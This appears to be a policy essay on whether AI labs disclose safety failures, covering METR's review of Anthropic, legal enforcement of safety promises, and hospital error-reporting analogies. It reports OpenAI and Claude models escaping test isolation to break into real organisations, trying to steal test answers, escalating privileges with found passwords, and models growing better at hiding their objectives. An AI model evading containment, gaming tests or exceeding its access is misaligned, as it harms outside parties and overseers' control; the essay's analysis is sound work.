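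Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His reason for secrecy is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to rivals and may be dangerous if everyone uses them. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason. Only people who have read the redacted passages can tell whether Anthropic was doing that. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

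METR published three rounds of reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports in 2026, on different terms.

| Published | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The February report's section on automated research and some non-public material | Could veto publication | Nothing |
| 20 October | The August report's section on misaligned models | Could veto publication or redact | Nothing |
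| 5 November | The August report's section on automated research, and eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had seen far less in the earlier reviews, so there was less to redact, and the later increase in redactions doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers started work before Anthropic announced new arrangements that give independent evaluators more access than the reviewers had, and they expect different terms in future.

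METR criticized the employee survey in Anthropic's February report even though Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic planned to correct the report, but METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended that people read the original. This precaution is useful because a company that can fix its report before the criticism appears can make the critic look mistaken.

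### A declaration to investors

Anthropic finally declared that it had met the threshold on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment. It did so in the documents for its share sale. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph and found that Anthropic's account became less comfortable each time:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
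- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. It would be hard to accuse Anthropic of hiding something it told prospective shareholders, but people who care about AI safety and don't read share prospectuses could easily have missed the news.

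The declaration somewhat supports the idea that lighter consequences make honesty easier. Anthropic relied on forecasts, which a reluctant company could easily have called inconclusive. The declaration no longer obliged Anthropic to stop or slow its work unilaterally, and the company mainly has to continue safety plans it had already announced.

The timing suggests this can't be the whole explanation. The consequences were just as light in August, when Anthropic gave readers the impression that it was safely below the threshold, so something else must have changed by November.

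METR's scrutiny may help explain Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic knew that an outside team had read its private estimate and would soon publish a view of it. METR's access ended on 29 October, and four days later Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 6 November, the METR researcher Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Any reader could compare METR's findings with the wording of the policy, as she had, so by then Anthropic would have found it awkward to keep saying that it had not met the threshold.

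The facts had also changed, because the August report described models from mid-July and Anthropic had newer ones by late October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Perhaps Anthropic was below the threshold in July and above it in November, and reported both correctly. It was also selling shares, which gives a company legal reasons to be careful about what it leaves out.

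The finding was also partly good news for Anthropic. Evidence that AI has roughly doubled the pace of a lab's progress may alarm a safety researcher but delight an investor. A declaration that a model could help terrorists build weapons has no such appeal to investors. The threshold for AI-accelerated research is therefore an easier test of a lab's honesty than most other thresholds.

I doubt that a single cause explains these dates. Light consequences may have been necessary for the declaration but not sufficient.

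Even the light consequences may not all apply yet. The policy's rule on outside review and its narrow promise to delay development apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold as a company, but in a document dated the day before, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met it, though it was uncertain.

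Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that crossed it, so it isn't clear whether its duties for highly capable models have begun. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". The ambiguity may be unintentional, because the threshold measures a company's pace while the duties apply to particular models. To its credit, Anthropic did not rewrite the rule after meeting it, and version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

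General news coverage barely relied on the policy. AP (2026) reported in its headline that Anthropic was speeding up its development amid calls to slow down, and in its summary that the company was working about twice as fast as a year earlier. It was specialists such as Cotra and Zinner who asked whether Anthropic had crossed a limit it had set for itself. Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing the investigation and wished it had redacted less, but accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all.

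### When the consequences are heavier

In August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached its Critical cyber threshold, even though its framework then required it to slow development. No outsider could have tested Astra then, so OpenAI probably could have kept quiet for a while or run more tests until it got a more convenient answer. Instead it treated uncertain evidence with caution, knowing this would delay a product. This counts against the simple claim that heavier consequences make labs avoid bad findings.

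It doesn't count against Karnofsky's version. He was worried about requirements that a company could meet only by stopping for years, but OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its warning. A lab has much less reason to distort its judgement if it expects a delay of a few weeks than if it expects to lose its place in the industry.

OpenAI was already under scrutiny over cyber risks. Seventeen days before the warning about Astra, it had admitted that some of its models had broken into another company's systems.

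### Tests that reached real companies

That admission concerned an accident in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

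On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. In a later technical report, OpenAI says it detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated, so it might well have disclosed the attack even if Hugging Face hadn't. The public can't tell, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack before OpenAI said anything publicly.

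OpenAI published more on 26 August: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report, and a link to an investigation by METR. Outsiders would have struggled to discover some of this information. OpenAI's agents had begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they had caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI also acknowledged that its product guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

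These admissions make OpenAI look worse because they show it had warnings. They are better evidence of candour than the first statement, which identified who was behind an attack people already knew about. But OpenAI made them after five weeks of questions. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency only two days after the first statement.

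Anthropic then looked for similar accidents of its own, going through more than 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each incident, a Claude model reached the internet during a test and got into a real organisation's systems.

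Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had left the connection open, and the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data. It accepted full responsibility and suspended all cyber tests that might reach the public internet.

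Two of the three organisations didn't know that anyone had been in their systems until Anthropic told them. That disclosure is the strongest sign of candour in any of these cases, because the incidents might well have stayed secret if Anthropic had said nothing.

Anthropic already had the transcripts, but it went back through them only after an accident at OpenAI. Without that accident, Anthropic might have remained unaware of three break-ins by its own models.

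OpenAI's statement probably also made it easier for Anthropic to make its own. In the earlier example, a lab with no relevant promise lost 20 by admitting a failure and 100 if somebody exposed it, so it could expect to lose less by hiding the failure when the chance of discovery was below 20%. If a lab loses only 10 by admitting a failure just after a rival has admitted something similar, that cut-off falls to 10%. The chance of discovery probably rises too, because companies start checking their records for signs of AI agents and staff who know about the failure can see that others are talking.

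*Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) presented the news as a disclosure that came days after a similar one by OpenAI. It also described Anthropic as having checked for such incidents and encouraged other labs to do the same. The next lab to disclose an incident would not have been alone in doing so, but a lab that had refused to check when asked would have found it harder to defend itself if an incident came out later.

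Safety promises played a small part in this. People get angry when a company's software breaks into someone else's computers, whether or not the company broke a promise. The frameworks deal mainly with what models can do and what safeguards they need, and much less with containing the tests themselves. Xinhua didn't mention Anthropic's safety policy, while Alspach asked whether labs isolate their tests well enough.

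### A safeguard that wasn't there

Anthropic's August report also included a failure much more closely related to its promises. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), which reviews all 186 pages for their relevance to cyber security, points out an eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, affected protection against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk in that area, though not above "low".

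Protection of this kind is central to the policy. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. If the eleven-month gap was in those classifiers, it was open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, because any eleven-month period between May 2025 and August 2026 includes that February. In that case, the company was assuring the public about a safeguard that was partly not working.

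This is an important example of the difference between promising an outcome and promising a report. Whether or not the gap was technically a breach, it fell short of what most people would take the promise about classifiers to mean. But Anthropic had also promised to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it had described earlier, generally in the next Risk Report, and it could keep that promise only by admitting the gap. The August report doesn't indicate how long Anthropic waited between finding the gap and disclosing it, but the regular schedule gave staff a set time to look back and a place to report what they found.

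The reaction to Anthropic's disclosure of its mistakes should encourage a lab that is considering a similar disclosure. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critic who had been sceptical of these reports wrote that he had been wrong. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but he had not expected Anthropic to tell everyone about them, and he thought slightly better of the company as a result. When a lab admits a mistake, readers who already assume that labs make mistakes learn more about its honesty than its competence.

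But Mowshowitz is an unusually attentive reader, and the gap was one item in a very long document. A lab can't expect the same reaction to a short news story about an unguarded model and biological weapons.

### A missing report

Criticism of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release rested almost entirely on Google's earlier promise. Google released the model without a model card, and anyone who looked for the card could see that it was missing, so no leak was needed. Fortune reported the broken promise within about two weeks, and British lawmakers were still complaining about it in August, even though Google had published a card by then.

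Google's late document drew an explicit charge of bad faith, although no one had shown that Gemini was dangerous or that Google was hiding a bad result. That charge rarely appeared in coverage of Anthropic's incidents, even though a late document is a small failure compared with a break-in at three organisations. Google's promise gave critics something definite to check and a simple accusation to make.

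This helps enforce reporting promises but could reduce candour about anything else. A lab that learns from Google's experience will publish its model cards on time, but won't necessarily put more in them. Outsiders can't easily tell a card that omits an awkward result from one that had none to report.

### The failures nobody hears about

All of these cases are public, and that makes them a poor guide to how often labs are candid. A failure reaches the public record only if somebody finds it and somebody reports it. Leaving aside leaks and outside discoveries, the number of failures that a lab reports is

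*R* = *F* × *d* × *c*

where *F* is the number of failures, *d* the share that the lab detects, and *c* the share of detected failures that it discloses. Suppose a careful lab has 10 failures, detects 80% of them and discloses every one it detects. It reports 8. A careless lab has 30 failures, detects 20% and discloses half of those, so it reports 3. Someone who counts admissions will think that the careful lab is almost three times as dangerous, when it has a third as many failures.

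Anthropic's three incidents show how much detection could affect what a lab reports. Before 23 July 2026, *d* for those incidents was zero, so Anthropic reported none, though it hadn't concealed anything. After a week of reading transcripts it had three to report, which made its record look worse than that of a lab that had never searched for incidents.

The same problem affects what we can learn from outsiders' findings. Anthropic had shown METR the private version of its August report, so METR could say that the public version understated the acceleration. METR can't make that comparison for a lab that doesn't give it access. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. xAI, which explains none of its revisions, is not on the list. The labs most open to inspection will tend to receive the most published criticism, and a careless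 reader may take that as evidence that they are the worst.

METR also depends to some extent on the companies it judges, which have given it access and free use of their models. Its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that this hasn't made it timid. But readers see only the assessments that the labs agreed to, and a lab can refuse the next one.

Victims provide a partial check on what labs report, because a lab doesn't choose them. Hugging Face reported the attack on it before OpenAI identified the attacker. In Anthropic's incidents, though, at most one of the three affected organisations had noticed anything. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but if victims generally noticed only a third of such break-ins, they would miss two for every one they could report. Many other failures, such as a lenient reading of a test, have no victim who could notice them.

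A better estimate of candour would start from failures that someone found without relying on the lab to disclose them. An auditor with access to internal records could draw a random sample of serious incidents and check how many the lab had already made public. If the lab had published 5 of 20 sampled incidents, the estimated disclosure rate would be 25%, though with a sample that small the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that. Repeating this before and after a lab makes a new promise would come much closer to showing whether the promise had made it more candid. The auditors that leading labs have agreed to hire by the end of December could do this, if their contracts let them see the records and publish the count.

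## What changes when a safety promise can be enforced by law

A regulator or a court can order a lab to hand over its records and penalise it for what they show, whereas an auditor hired by the lab sees only what the contract allows. By late 2026, four bodies of law could give legal weight to a lab's voluntary safety promise.

| Route | What exposes a lab to liability | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
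| California's SB 53 | Not publishing or not following its own framework, not reporting incidents, misleading statements about catastrophic risk | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not assessing and reducing serious risks from its most capable models | European Commission |
| Consumer protection | Claims likely to mislead reasonable customers | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general |
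| Securities law | False or misleading statements that matter to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission, shareholders |

### California enforces the lab's own rules

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident involving their model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover topics including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights, but the company chooses where to put a threshold and what to do when a model reaches it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini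 that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law then requires the company to follow the framework it published.

A company can still change its rules, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The hypothetical lab that deletes a promise on Monday and releases the model on Friday could comply with SB 53, as long as it published both in time. The rule should end unexplained revisions. It doesn't require an itemised list of changes, though, and Zhu found that companies left out many changes even when they published long explanations.

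The law also requires a report with each new model, including a summary of the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If Google repeated its 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro today, it would risk a fine as well as criticism. Calling the release "experimental" might be a defence, because the law exempts models that a developer shares mainly to develop or evaluate them.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, so a lab can admit an incident to the state without immediate publicity. But the definition of an incident is narrow and mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. A break-in at another company that injured nobody, such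 as the one at Hugging Face, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. An official finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules would probably worry the company more than the fine.

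### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code gives signatories an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to show it by other means.

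Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By Rijo's figures, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. Three percent of that is roughly $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation in California.

The Code is also more specific than SB 53. Signatories must assess four named risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, define measurable tiers of risk, and record how and why they change their frameworks. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version within five business days and report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Most of this information goes to the regulator, so the Code may make a lab more candid with officials without the public learning much.

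OpenAI and Anthropic both use these four categories in the frameworks they wrote to comply with the law. The Code is probably the reason, since SB 53's list of dangers doesn't include harmful manipulation.

### The allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. It said OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September without the risk tiers described in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it didn't follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have followed the framework but failed to publish an adequate summary of its assessments. The attorney general could find out which happened by asking for the internal records.

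OpenAI, which said it was confident in its compliance, told Forlini that the framework "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements". That description makes the framework sound like an account of work OpenAI already does under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project reads it as a set of steps OpenAI must take for every model. A court would have to decide between these readings, and its decision would matter to every other developer that has written a second framework.

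The complaint against OpenAI is an allegation by the Midas Project, a campaign group working from public documents, and only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53. If a court found against OpenAI, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier did. The Midas Project would have had much less to complain about if OpenAI had written only that it would consider these risks where appropriate.

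### Claims made to customers

American consumer law can apply to any public claim, not only those in a company's safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Because the test is how customers would understand the claim, a company can't rely on an exception in a footnote to correct a misleading headline.

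The FTC has used this power for decades to enforce privacy policies, which companies also write for themselves and can change. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, told customers it would not rent out their personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting the information out without consent, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that breaking the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The sum was small, but the case showed companies that rewriting a promise doesn't necessarily release them from what they told existing customers.

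The comparison with AI is loose because Gateway's customers had already handed over their information, whereas a change to a safety framework mostly affects models that don't exist yet. The promise would also need to have mattered to customers, and there is little evidence that anyone buys a model because of a safety framework. A business that signed a long contract because a lab had promised a particular safeguard would have a better argument.

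CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. These demands for evidence are not accusations, and the FTC may not bring a case.

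Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about how safe ChatGPT is, especially for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that the states' theory concerns what OpenAI told people and doesn't require showing that the model is dangerous. No court had tested the claims when he wrote in late October. Because the suits concern an everyday product rather than catastrophic risk, a ruling might have little direct bearing on safety frameworks, but it could still affect how boldly labs advertise their safeguards.

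Neely, a former lawyer who advises companies on AI, thinks somebody eventually tests every safety claim. He would rather an outside evaluator do it than a court, because the evaluator is cheaper and the company can choose when to invite one. His example is the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, which gives six METR staff company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say whether it thinks they were justified. This arrangement depends on Anthropic's agreement, though. A lab with something to hide is less likely to invite an evaluator in, but a court can subpoena it without its agreement.

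### Aspirations and facts

Investors who sue over a company's statements must show that a statement was false or misleading and that it mattered. American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over general statements of good intentions, which they call puffery, because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on such statements and nobody can show that they are false.

Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found he had broken the company's standards of business conduct. Shareholders sued because Hewlett-Packard had promoted those standards and Hurd had publicly endorsed them. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim. It held that a code of conduct expresses what a company hopes for and doesn't assure investors that everyone obeys it. The judges also worried that a different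 rule could turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

Companies have a harder time defending safety claims in court when the claims can be checked. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy. The company had told investors that it put safety first and had published accident rates that compared well with the rest of the industry. Shareholders alleged that the true rates were much higher. In *In re Massey Energy* (2012), a federal judge refused to dismiss the case as one about puffery. Massey's buyer later settled for $265 million, so no jury decided whether Massey had misled investors.

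By this standard, Anthropic's old statement that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable" is about as legally safe as a statement can be. If a lab told investors that a specific classifier was protecting a specific model when the classifier had stopped working, a court would be more likely to treat the claim like Massey's accident rates.

A promise about the future falls somewhere between the two. A company that promises to pause and later doesn't has not necessarily lied to investors. They would generally have to show that it never meant to pause, or that it knew at the time of facts that made the promise misleading. Securities law is therefore poorly suited to punishing an honest change of mind. It is better suited to the complaint specialists made about Anthropic in February 2026, that people at the company had made a policy sound firmer than it was. But those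 people were not addressing shareholders, and nobody has shown that they were insincere.

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. It kept this quiet, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the risks it faced had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the same appeals court applied this reasoning and allowed much of the shareholders' case to proceed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If an AI lab has an accident when it is about to sell shares, its safest course is to disclose what happened.

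### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Once the registration takes effect, buyers of the shares can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in the prospectus without proving intent to mislead. The website The State of AI argues that this makes the prospectus different from Anthropic's earlier warnings, because for years the company could talk about existential risk with few consequences and even benefit commercially.

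Some of the language is still aspirational. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

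Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought this left the company wide leeway to decide how to measure the benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The structure gives directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't oblige them to make any particular sacrifice. ABC News also notes that Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force.

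The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing contain more facts. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they run to almost 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic had already announced its testing accidents in July, but the filing put unpleasant details in front of prospective investors, as one would expect after the Alphabet case.

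Anthropic also told investors that the abilities of its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A warning like this informs investors, but it also protects the company by making a lawsuit harder to win if safeguards do fall behind. Nolan quotes a similar passage, where Anthropic said that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

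Critics disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both may be right, because lawyers can insist on including every accident and known weakness but have less reason to object to an overly calm tone.

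The clearest passage about reputation concerns a safety position that Anthropic kept. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. This is evidence that standing by a limit can hurt a company, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would lose by breaking a promise, the effect the hypocrisy experiments tried to measure.

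The filing also contains promises that other companies can enforce. Rijo reports that in the amended version of 2 November, Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power and other infrastructure came to about $895 billion. Some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put it in default on others. If Anthropic paused development for a year, it would have to leave most of those bills unpaid or pay for computers it wasn't fully using. Contracts of that size could easily take priority over a non-binding safety goal.

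### A fine for the breach and a fine for hiding it

Legal penalties might change the lab's choice in the earlier example, where it decides whether to admit a failure. After an outcome promise, the lab lost 60 if it admitted the failure and 160 if it hid the failure and someone exposed it, so admitting it had the lower expected loss when the chance of exposure was above 37.5%. Suppose a law now adds a fine of 20 for breaking the promise, and perhaps a second fine for hiding the breach.

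| | Cost of admitting | Cost of hiding if discovered | Admission is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no law | 60 | 160 | 37.5% |
| Fine of 20 for the breach | 80 | 180 | about 44% |
| The same, plus 20 for hiding it | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| The same, but 100 for hiding it | 80 | 280 | about 29% |

A law that fines the lab for breaking the promise, but not for hiding the breach, makes the lab less likely to be candid. Even an equal fine for hiding the breach doesn't quite undo this, because the lab loses proportionally more by confessing than it did without the law. With these numbers, the law makes the lab more candid only if the fine for hiding the breach exceeds about 33, or roughly 1.7 times the fine for the breach itself. SB 53 caps both fines at $1 million, though a court can consider severity and fine a lab that owned up much less.

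Enforcement also raises the chance of discovery. The FTC can demand documents, and SB 53 protects employees in safety roles who report serious dangers. If these measures raised the chance from 30% to 45%, the lab in the third row would expect to lose 90 by hiding the failure and 80 by admitting it, so it would admit it. It would also have more reason to prevent the next failure, because hiding one would no longer reduce its expected loss.

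Most of the evidence that law makes labs more candid comes from the amended prospectus, where Anthropic first declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's assessment was coming out at the same time, so the disclosure can't be attributed to securities law alone. Evidence on SB 53 will take longer, because California's first anonymised summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027.

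### Fewer promises, or promises in another document

Liability for broken promises also gives labs a reason to promise less. Meta is the plainest example. It signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which carried no penalty, but refused to sign the EU Code in 2025, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it said went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of Meta's main rivals, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the full Code, so the threat of enforcement doesn't deter every company.

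Another response is to separate legally enforceable promises from voluntary ones. In August 2025, the risk assessment section of Anthropic's public page on voluntary commitments listed only its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework that December, just before SB 53 took effect, and by July 2026 the section listed both. Anthropic says the framework is for complying with SB 53 and other rules, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and reflects what the company considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

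There is a good argument for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the legally binding one. If everything a lab wrote about safety became binding, its lawyers would strike out whatever it wasn't sure of achieving. A voluntary policy lets it state ambitious goals, such as those in Anthropic's Roadmap. But the goals outsiders care about most may end up in the document nobody can enforce. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing looks suspicious, but Karnofsky had been pushing for that change since February 2025, long before the law passed.

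How well the separation works is also uncertain. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court could decide that a voluntary policy qualifies. The ban on misleading statements covers a company's claims about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in a policy it calls voluntary. Consumer and securities law don't depend on the document's title either.

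Anthropic's binding compliance framework is broader than its voluntary policy in some areas and narrower in others. The framework covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and the voluntary policy has no threshold for either. The voluntary policy does have a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic said in November it had met, but Anthropic doesn't list that risk for the compliance framework. California's requirement that a company follow its framework therefore probably doesn't cover what Anthropic does next about automated AI research, unless a court treats the voluntary policy as a framework too.

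## What other industries show about punishing or protecting admissions

Only a handful of AI labs make detailed safety promises, and none has done so for much more than three years. That record is too short to show whether labs admit fewer failures when admissions hurt them more. Hospitals and airlines have faced the same problem for decades, and more than a thousand companies have set public climate targets whose deadlines have passed.

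### The hospital units with more known mistakes

In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found more drug errors in hospital units with better leadership, though she had expected fewer. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, she studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, counting those that harmed a patient or could have. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

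Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the units matched exactly. Edmondson attributed this to staff in these units being more willing to report mistakes. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but only 0.31, which could easily be chance, for errors that investigators could also find in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and that ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit.

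Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. A unit with a tenth as many known errors as another may be safer, or it may just report fewer of its errors. Her data also can't show that openness made care safer, though a unit that hides its mistakes will struggle to learn from them.

Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* adds that the differences appeared between units in the same hospital, and that Edmondson traced them to particular doctors and nurse managers. If AI labs are similar, a company's public promise to report bad results may matter less than how a team leader reacts when an engineer reports one.

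### Paying patients before they sue

Many hospitals have feared that admitting an error would invite a lawsuit. In July 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating every malpractice claim itself. If it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation; otherwise, it explained why it had found none and defended itself vigorously. By February 2003 it was also looking for injuries before patients complained and using the findings to improve care.

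*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after the change. The "after" period starts in February 2003 for the first two figures below and in July 2001 for the other two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 | 2.13 | 0.75 |
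| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes. Michigan had reformed its malpractice law in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. If the health system's rate would have dropped to 5.5 anyway, the programme reduced it by about 1, not the 2.5 that the table suggests. The rate was flat until 2001 and fell afterwards, which is some evidence that the programme worked, but another change around the same time could have had the same effect. Several of the researchers also worked for the health system they were evaluating.

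Staff also reported far more incidents, from 2,660 in the year before the programme began to 15,650 seven years later. However, reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000, so something else had started the increase. The safer conclusion is that staff didn't stop reporting when the hospital began telling patients about its errors.

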